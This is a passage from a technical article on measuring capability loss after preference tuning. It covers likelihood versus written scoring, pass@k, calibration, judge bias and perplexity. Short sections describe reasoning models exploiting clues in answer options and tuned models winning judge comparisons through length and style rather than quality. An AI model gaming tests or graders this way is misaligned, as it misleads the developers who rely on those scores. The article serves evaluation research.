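The largest model loses 16 points under letter scoring and one point on written answers, but gains four when the option sequence is scored. The smallest model gains 39 points on written answers, while its sequence score barely changes. Some of that 39-point gain may only reflect that the base model wrote answers nobody could grade. The chat versions also went through supervised tuning, so the changes don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

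Tuning can raise or lower agreement between the methods. On MMLU, the letter choice matched the written answer 69.3% of the time for the base LLaMA-2-7B and 81.4% for the chat version. For Mistral-7B, agreement fell from 43.5% to 39.2%.

### Newer models, and models that reason first

The models in those studies are old, and newer ones follow formatting instructions much better. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on eight open-weight models with RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. The median gap between the two methods was 2.8 points, but the largest was 40.9.

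They also retested the written answers with a standardised set-up, which included clearer prompts, enough room for reasoning and a language model to extract the final choice. The last column here averages those scores over the benchmark's five tasks:

| Model | Likelihood | Written, original set-up | Written, standardised set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B-DPO | 84.2 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
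| Gemma-4-31B | 86.6 | 45.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.7 | 25.5 | 84.7 |

Gemma's 41-point gap comes from a fault in the original written test, since Gemma's likelihood score almost matches its standardised one. For Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS, likelihood scoring fails. It puts GPT-OSS at about the level of random guessing among four options, but the model gets 85% when it can write properly. The original written test gave GPT-OSS nearly the same wrong score, so agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right.

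Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS both reason before they answer, which probably explains their low likelihood scores. A model that starts with several paragraphs of reasoning has not settled on an answer at the first token. (The result for the DPO-tuned RedSage model is a useful counterexample to any idea that preference tuning always spoils likelihood scoring.)

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the first token in such models. The experiment forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable opening tokens and then let them finish. A base checkpoint's accuracy fell from 70% after the most probable opening to 55% after the twentieth. Gemma4-31B-it put almost all its probability on one opening but was about equally accurate after any of the 20, so its preference for that opening had little to do with accuracy.

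*Inferring from Logits* (2025) let Llama-3-8B-Instruct reason through MMLU's college mathematics questions, then read the letter probabilities just before the final answer. The results were worse than reading the probabilities at the first token. The test covered one subject and one model, which wasn't trained to reason at length, so the method may deserve another try. But writing out the reasoning uses most of the compute that likelihood scoring would otherwise save.

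*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) removed the multiple-choice format by turning each option into a statement, such as "Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius". A model was correct if the true statement had the lowest perplexity. Across 95 non-reasoning models, instruction tuning had little effect on this score but improved accuracy when models were prompted to choose an answer. In a preliminary comparison of 51 models, ordinary likelihood scoring with the options shown behaved much like prompting.

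This suggests that much of the change in a multiple-choice score after tuning comes from a change in the model's skill at choosing an option. Ranking statements by perplexity could therefore help check whether the model's knowledge has survived. The ranking is imprecise, though, because the two best statements usually had almost the same perplexity, and a small change in wording or style could reverse their order.

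### Qwen's maths loss and its steady MMLU score

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, provide what looks like a clear example of likelihood scoring missing a loss. They used supervised tuning on dialogues to turn two base models into chat models, then used DPO to train a single added layer. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how strongly the preference tuning affects the output. At each token, the model combines two sets of logits (the raw scores that become probabilities):

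$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the SFT model, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the DPO-tuned model. Setting $\lambda = 2$ extrapolates beyond what the training produced. Zhu and colleagues tested each setting on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model and test | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
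|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.39 | 70.37 | 69.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 82.22 | 72.71 | 65.50 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU | 59.78 | 59.91 | 60.01 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 57.01 | 60.65 | 54.74 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the overall decline in reasoning as slight, which is fair for MMLU but not for Qwen's results on GSM8K. Qwen lost 9.5 points on GSM8K at the strength it was trained for and nearly 17 at double strength, while anyone monitoring only MMLU would have seen a loss of one or two points. Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, and its GSM8K score rose before falling to about two points below where it started.

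They ran both tests without worked examples in a standard evaluation harness, but did not report the settings for each task. By default, the harness scores MMLU by comparing the likelihoods of the options, and GSM8K by extracting a number from a written solution. The two tests therefore differ in both the skill they measure and how they are scored. Tuning may have damaged Qwen's maths but not its general knowledge, or it may have damaged its ability to write long solutions, which likelihood scoring can't detect. Qwen may also have changed how it presents its final number, so that the grader failed to find it.

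Llama's results show that this kind of tuning doesn't always cause a large loss when a test scores written answers, but they don't establish what caused Qwen's results. Researchers could separate the explanations by having Qwen write its answers to the MMLU questions, giving it answer options for the maths problems, and reading its failed GSM8K solutions.

The damage may have gone beyond maths. On MT-Bench, which uses a judge model to grade conversations, Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.01 to 5.58 at double strength, while its first-turn score rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. But ordinary DPO on the same data, with all the weights trained, raised the second-turn score to 7.80, so the added layer or the extrapolation must partly explain the drop. The GSM8K loss may also be larger than ordinary DPO would cause.

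### Shortcuts in the options

A multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows, even when the model would give the same choice in writing. The model only has to tell the correct answer from a few wrong ones, rather than produce a correct answer itself as it would for an open question, and the options may contain clues.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose answers from the options alone, without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 87% on HellaSwag. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. The experiment therefore shows that the options contain clues to the correct answers, but not how much an ordinary model uses them.

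Clues of this kind can make a loss look smaller. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and gets 40% of the rest right from clues, for a score of 76%. If tuning reduces what it knows to 50%, the score falls to 70%, so a loss of ten points looks like six. (The usual correction for guessing would recover only eight of the ten, because it assumes that guesses are random.)

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead of multiple choice. The model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. They compared both methods with a rule-based check of the model's free answers on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Multiple choice scored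 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit for problems the model had not solved. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matching model of 1.7 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues found a similar gap on MMLU. They removed questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following", which left 7,223. On these, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 54.0% by letter and 39.7% when it answered freely, with GPT-4 matching each free answer to the nearest option. GPT-4's matches agreed with human ones only about 80% of the time, so the size of the gap is approximate.

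Reasoning models may be better at exploiting the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple choice predicted performance well only if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. An evaluator can show the question first and the options later, but the model must then write out its reasoning, which is slower than likelihood scoring.

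### Where likelihood scoring still helps

Likelihood scoring is still the natural choice for comparing pretrained checkpoints, because they don't reliably write gradable answers. It can also serve as a frequent, low-compute check during preference tuning, provided that the model normally answers without reasoning first. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) similarly converts tests with written answers into likelihood-based versions, as a substitute that needs less compute.

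Before the run starts, the developer should check whether likelihood scoring can substitute for written answers on the model being tuned. The developer can have the baseline write answers to a few hundred of the same questions and compare each answer with its likelihood-based choice. If they mostly match, the developer can use likelihood scoring for intermediate checkpoints and record the total probability the model assigns to the answer letters. The developer should repeat the written test whenever that total drops sharply, and on every checkpoint that might be released, regardless of its likelihood score.

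A fall in the likelihood score is a reason to run the written test early, before concluding that the model has regressed. If only the written score has fallen, the model probably still ranks the right answer first, and the next step is to read its written answers.

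## Benchmarks in which the model writes its answer

Generative scoring can catch refusals and faulty reasoning that likelihood scoring misses, but the score also depends on how the evaluator prompts the model, samples from it and reads its answer. Preference tuning changes how a model writes, so it can change the score at any of these steps without changing the skill being tested.

### From prompt to score

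The evaluator starts by putting the question into a chat template, which adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers normally tune a model with one particular template. Without it, the model may behave oddly, for example by continuing the question instead of answering it. A test that leaves the template out can therefore show a loss that users of the right template would not see.

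The sampling settings determine how the model picks each token. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable one. At temperature 1, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens more strongly. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and tuning raises the probability of the right one from 60% to 90%. The average score at temperature 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the greedy score is 1 both times. A developer who tested the baseline greedily and the tuned model at temperature 1 would see the score fall from 1 to 0.9, even though the model had improved.

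Most tests also limit the length of an answer. Suppose 80% of a model's complete answers are right, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong. If tuning makes answers longer, so that 15% hit the limit instead of 2%, the score falls from 78% to 68% with no loss of skill.

Training can also shift this error in the other direction. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning for reasoning. It reports that 21.6% of a 4-billion-parameter base model's answers ran past a limit of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 1.2% after training. Some of the gain in such a comparison may come simply from the model finishing more of its answers.

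A script then has to find the final answer in the text. Many scripts for maths problems take the last number. If a tuned model writes "The answer is 12" and then offers to show 2 other methods, the script extracts 2 and the grader marks the answer wrong. The grader can also be too strict about form, as in the false collapse that Yuan found in the extraction task.

### The ChatGPT drift study of 2023

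The best-known false alarm of this kind dates from July 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and some of the drops were enormous:

| Test | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime (500 questions) | 97.6% → 2.4% | 7.4% → 86.8% |
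| Code accepted exactly as written (50 problems) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

The coding problems came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt asked for code only, but the June models enclosed the program in the formatting marks a chat window needs to display code properly. LeetCode's automatic judge tried to run the whole response and rejected it.

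Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study had penalized the newer model for output that was meant to be helpful, and that it had not checked whether the code was correct. The second criticism was only partly right, because LeetCode's judge did test the programs, but the score combined correctness with formatting. The table's last row comes from an expanded version of the paper, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured correctness separately from formatting. GPT-4's code had improved, from 26 correct programs out of 50 to 35.

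The prime-number test had a different fault. All 500 of its numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite numbers (products of two primes) from the same range and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". A model that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, scores 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, which averages to 50%. The apparent collapse was therefore a change in which answer the model guessed. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually listed the possible divisors without doing the divisions.

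The expanded paper includes another maths test that is harder to dismiss, in which the models had to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 when you repeatedly add the squares of their digits. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in the June version, but without that prompt it rose from 27% to 32%. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to reason, and its average response on the prime-number test shrank from 821 characters to about four.

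In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that there was no evidence the model had lost capabilities, and that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit them. But they accepted that a change in behaviour can harm users about as much as a loss of capability. OpenAI did not explain what it had changed between the two versions, so the case is a lesson about testing rather than evidence about preference tuning.

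### Why accuracy on one attempt can hide a loss

Generative scores can also miss real losses. A benchmark usually scores one attempt per question or averages the scores of several. The average score across questions can hold steady or rise while the model becomes unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

Pass@k measures this. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

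$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over its problems. In practice, an evaluator draws $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and estimates pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is one minus the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before tuning, the model solves the first on 50% of attempts and the second on 10%. After tuning, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

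| Attempts ($k$) | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 47% | 48% |
| 4 | 64% | 50% |
| 16 | 91% | 50% |

With one attempt, the tuned model looks ten points better. With 16, it is 41 points worse.

For a chatbot that answers once, the tuned model may be the better product. The loss matters more when software generates many candidate programs and keeps one that passes its tests. It also matters if the developer plans more reinforcement learning, which needs the model to succeed occasionally so that there is something to reward.

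### What reasoning training does to pass@k

Most evidence on pass@k comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. RLVR is reasoning training rather than preference tuning, so this evidence shows what can happen to a tuned model but not how often preference tuning causes it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 during the run while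 pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that each model could solve. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

But some of the gain on one attempt may come from a change in format. The base models received no worked examples and often wrote unformatted or nonsensical answers, which training would have corrected.

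Raising the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Adding a small KL penalty did not help either, since it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL penalty will preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a similar pattern late in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 epochs and tested it on two hard benchmarks. From the fifth epoch to the last, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, but anyone monitoring only pass@1 would have missed the loss because pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%.

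Their explanation starts from the eight attempts the model makes at each problem during training. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise it, but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model was already most likely to produce.

The same experiments also support the other side of the debate. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more became unsolvable. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So a falling total can hide new skills as well as lost ones.

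Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, more strongly challenge the idea that reinforcement learning always narrows a model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RLVR directly to its checkpoints. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school maths problems. When they did supervised tuning first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that supervised tuning limits later exploration. However, the model was small, 32 attempts may be too few to show the losses that others found at 256, and the base checkpoints needed eight worked examples in the prompt while the trained ones had none.

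The token limit can distort these comparisons too. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, training lowered pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.483 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It raised pass@256 from 0.633 to 0.642 for the 4-billion-parameter model, but the base version of that model hit the limit on more than a fifth of its answers and might have scored higher than the trained version with a higher limit. Adding instructions on how to approach the problem raised the smaller trained model's score to 0.508, which suggests that it still had most of the solutions but needed prompting to produce them.

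The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) called the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning unresolved, but a developer can monitor a run without resolving it. The useful test is pass@k on problems the baseline rarely solves, because *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts losses there. On problems the baseline solves easily, at least one of many attempts will probably still succeed after tuning.

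### What preference tuning does to the range of answers

The more direct evidence on DPO is less alarming. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with supervised tuning on formal reasoning problems. At 4 billion parameters, both versions of the model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO version solved another 25, and only the supervised version solved another eight. The DPO version was also more likely to solve a problem on all four of four attempts, so DPO improved reliability with almost no change in coverage. These problems have checkable answers, though, and tuning toward people's tastes in conversation could have a different effect.

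*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested DPO on Qwen and Llama chat models with two datasets of human-written answers. In all four combinations, the human-written answers became less likely, but the models' generated text moved closer to human writing in three. When the researchers first fitted the models to the human answers and then applied DPO, the generated text moved further away in every case. The effect of preference tuning on variety therefore depends partly on the starting checkpoint, which is another reason to test the exact checkpoint used.

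Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Qwen3-14B, with its weights compressed to four bits, answered each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions ten times at temperature 1. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On a subset of 200 questions, the share was 28.5% for the chat model and 1% for the base model.

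To find out which stage was responsible, Liu ran the 200 questions on checkpoints from two open recipes:

| Recipe and measure | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3, average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

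Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the collapse to one group. The evidence is weak, because Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4% is only from three questions to eight. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount in each stage. In Tülu 3, whose final model also went through RLVR, variety increased slightly after SFT.

The main test also limited answers to 40 tokens. When Liu raised the limit to 200 on a set of 50 questions, the share of questions with one group fell from 32% to 8%. But a separate run of 200 questions with the longer limit gave 33.5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

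Giving the same answer every time is good if the answer is right, but some systems detect mistakes by checking whether repeated answers disagree, and this method can't catch a wrong answer that never varies. A developer whose product relies on it should measure how well it detects mistakes before and after tuning, even if accuracy is stable.

### Lost calibration

A model can also keep its accuracy while becoming much worse at signalling when it might be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

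$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 40% right, the error is 0.5.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven pretrained Gemma and Qwen models with their released chat versions on MMLU-Pro. Here are five of them:

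| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → chat | Calibration error, pretrained → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, but calibration error grew at least fivefold in every model. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. A benchmark that records only whether answers are right or wrong would not show this change.

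The comparison covers everything between pretraining and release, so it doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed. A developer can measure this by comparing the error on the SFT checkpoint with the error after preference tuning. Multiple-choice questions scored by likelihood are convenient for this.

Hu and colleagues recovered some calibration by averaging the weights of the pretrained and chat models. An equal mixture of the two Gemma-3-12B models had a calibration error of 0.27 and scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, better than either original. But it scored only 47.5% on IFEval, the instruction-following test, compared with 77.1% for the chat model. Hu and colleagues describe the best mixtures as superior to the chat models, which is true of accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro but not of instruction following.

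### When another model is the judge

Many requests, such as drafting an email, have no single right answer. Evaluators often ask another model to grade the response or to choose between two responses, and report how often the tuned model wins. This tests skills that exact matching can't measure, but it adds the grading model's errors to the score.

A judge is much more reliable when it has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching on competition maths problems and also tried DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Its agreement with the rule-based check, measured by Scott's $\pi$, was 0.98 with reference answers and 0.72 without.

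Judge models also tend to give higher scores to long, well-formatted answers, even when the content is no better. People often prefer such answers too, so this preference enters the data used for tuning. The tuned model then learns to write longer answers with more headings and lists, and the higher scores these receive can hide a regression.

Suppose a judge prefers the tuned model's answer with probability $\sigma(q + s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $q$ is the difference in quality, and $s$ is the advantage from length and style. If tuning makes the answers worse ($q = -0.4$) but gives them a style advantage ($s = 0.8$), the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons. Without the style advantage, it would win 40%.

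One way to correct for a judge's preference for longer answers is to fit a statistical model to its decisions, with the difference in length as a variable, and report the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. This can overcorrect if the extra length contains useful information. It also doesn't correct for the effects of headings or tone unless the model includes them. A simple check for length bias is to pad some of the baseline's answers without adding content and see whether the judge prefers the padded versions.

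The risk is greatest when the same model supplies the training preferences and judges the test, because tuning can then exploit that model's biases. A different judge helps but may share many of the same biases. A rising win rate is therefore weak evidence that no skill has declined, so the capability suite also needs tests whose answers a program or a person can check.

### Settings to freeze for the whole run

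Before tuning starts, the developer should fix every setting between the prompt and the score, and use the same ones for the baseline and all later checkpoints. It also helps to record a few figures that reveal when a setting has started to affect the result:

| Setting | What to fix | What to record at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Chat template, system prompt, worked examples | Some complete prompts, exactly as the model receives them |
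| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling limits, number of attempts | Pass@1, and pass@k on problems the baseline rarely solves |
| Token limit | One limit for all checkpoints | Average length and the share of answers that hit the limit |
| Extraction | One version of the script | Share of answers from which it extracts nothing |
| Grader | One strict and one lenient rule, plus the judge's version and prompt | Both scores, with length next to any win rate |
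| Software | Inference program and numerical precision | Version numbers |

The token limit should leave room for answers to grow, because a limit that suits the baseline may be too short later in the run. If the product has a strict limit, the developer should test with that limit too, since an unfinished answer is then a real failure.

Numerical precision can affect how varied a model's answers appear. When Liu ran a Mistral model on 30 questions, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 63.3% of the questions with four-bit weights and 26.7% with eight-bit weights. Under a stricter rule for grouping answers, the figure was 6.7% for both. A compressed checkpoint and a full-precision one can therefore appear to differ in variety even if tuning did not cause the difference.

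If the judge model changes during a run, for example because the provider withdraws the old one, the developer should regrade the baseline's saved answers with the new judge. If the prompt, sampling settings or token limit changes, the developer has to generate the baseline's answers again.

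## Held-out perplexity and the probability of known answers

To measure perplexity, an evaluator feeds the model text from outside its training data and records the probability it gives to each successive token. Because the model doesn't write anything, the result doesn't depend on sampling or a grader, and it avoids most of the settings that can distort a written test. But preference tuning trains a model to do something other than predict ordinary text, which makes a change in perplexity hard to interpret.

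### Loss per token, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability of "chocolate". If that is 0.25, the loss on the token is $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39 nats. The average over all $N$ tokens of a text is the loss per token, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity:

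$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss in nats. A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of 7.39, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If the loss rises 5% to 2.10, perplexity rises 10.5% to 8.17, because $e^{0.10}\approx 1.105$. Since the two percentages differ for the same change, reporting the difference in nats is clearest.

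Loss per token also depends on how the tokeniser cuts up the text. Bits per byte removes most of this dependence by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, $B$:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{N L}{B \ln 2}$$

Suppose one model splits a 9,000-byte passage into 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.00 nats per token, and another splits it into 1,800 tokens with an average loss of 2.15. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, at 0.62 bits compared with 0.64. Loss per token is enough within one tuning run because the tokeniser stays the same. Bits per byte is needed when the baseline is a previous release with a different tokeniser.

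### Why loss tracks capability across pretraining runs

Pretraining reduces the loss on text that covers so many subjects that a model has to learn a great deal to predict it well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity to compare AI developers' models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Small differences in loss can therefore matter.

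Loss is a reliable measure of capability only under certain conditions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even if their size, architecture or tokeniser differs, provided that they were pretrained on the same data. When they compared two transformer designs, accuracy on several tasks followed the same trend against loss for both. They warn that this relationship doesn't hold when the data changes. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested a milder change in data by training models of up to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text from one corpus. Improvements in held-out loss still came with better benchmark results.

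Preference tuning changes both the data and the objective, so a link between held-out perplexity and the probability of known answers may not survive it. Recent evidence doesn't test this, because it uses the base model's loss, measured before any tuning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, could predict the scores of 19 open reasoning models on a combined index of benchmarks from the base model's loss and the tuned model's release date ($R^2 = 0.90$). At a fixed base loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining.

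Even among base models of the same size, lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a better model after further training. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each on three kinds of task. The version with the lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

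The differences between the versions probably explain this. Several had been trained on other objectives, such as filling in missing spans of text, and ordinary perplexity penalises a model for that. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing spans instead, it predicted the better version in 61 to 70% of pairs. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in one pretraining setting. Among these, models with lower loss usually did better after fine-tuning, though several groups included exceptions.

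### How loss can rise without a loss of skill

Suppose that in some kind of text the next word is "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 nats on that word. If tuning shifts the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the loss rises to 1.23 nats. The model now predicts other people's writing less well, but it can still use either word correctly. Ivanov gives an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is.

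Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that this kind of rise is widespread. RLHF-tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo had higher perplexity than the base models on all nine collections of text tested, including web pages, Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with assistants. The rise on the conversations is surprising, since they resemble the data used for tuning. On text they had generated themselves, the tuned models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. A model's own outputs are therefore useless as held-out text, because the loss on them can fall while the loss on human writing rises.

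Overconfidence may not explain the whole rise in perplexity. Li and colleagues trained both the base and tuned models further on each collection, and the tuned models still predicted it less well. The tuned models also ranked likely continuations poorly, whereas simple overconfidence would have left the ranking unchanged. So the models had lost some ability to predict text, and the loss was not trivial to reverse. Perplexity can't show whether they had also become worse at tasks that users care about. Because the comparison starts from the base models, it also includes the effects of supervised tuning.

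A developer can estimate how much of a rise in perplexity comes from overconfidence by dividing the tuned model's logits by a single temperature. They choose the temperature that minimises the loss on one half of the held-out text, then measure the loss on the other half. Doing the same for the baseline keeps the comparison fair. If most of the rise disappears, the model has mainly become too sure of its predictions. Any rise that remains has another cause, which could still be a change of style rather than a loss of capability.

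### Which text to hold out

Text that resembles the pretraining data, such as web pages and books, covers the widest range of skills. Loss on this text is also the most likely to give a false alarm, because a chat model has learned to answer users rather than continue documents. The documents should date from after the model's training data ends, as Ivanov's did, so the model can't have memorised them. If the run mixes pretraining text into its objective, as InstructGPT's did, loss on similar text is partly a training target and will look better than loss on other text.

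Measuring loss separately on text from particular domains, such as French news or Python code, makes it easier to see where a change has happened. Much of the effect of chat tuning should be common to all domains, so it is useful to compare them with each other. If the loss rises by 0.05 nats on English news and 0.30 nats on French news, the extra 0.25 is a reason to test the model's French. It isn't proof of damage, since tuning on English conversations could make the model less likely to continue in French while leaving it able to translate.

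Scoring correct answers to test questions comes closest to measuring a skill. The evaluator puts the question in the usual chat template and computes the log-probability of a reference answer. This is likelihood scoring without the wrong options, and it is also sensitive to how the answer is worded. If the tuned model tends to start with "The capital is", the probability of "Paris" as the first word may fall from 0.80 to 0.02, a drop of 3.7 nats in log-probability. Including the opening words in the prompt and scoring only the name helps. Long reference answers make the problem worse, because every difference in wording between the model's style and the writer's lowers the score.

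### Losses that the average hides

Averaging can also hide serious damage. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text carry its facts, such as names and dates, and that the loss on each of these rises by 2 nats. The average loss rises by only $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$ nats, and perplexity by 2%, but the probability of each factual token falls to about a seventh of its earlier value, for instance from 0.80 to 0.11. If the loss on each of the other tokens falls by just 0.02 nats, perhaps because the text suits the model's new style, the average stays almost the same.

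The remedy is to split the loss into groups of tokens. The change in the average is

$$\Delta L = \sum_g f_g\,\Delta L_g$$

where $f_g$ is the share of tokens in group $g$ and $\Delta L_g$ is the change in loss within that group. The evaluator already has the loss for every token, so the split needs no further runs of the model. In the example, the factual tokens would show a rise of 2.00 nats, which nobody would overlook.

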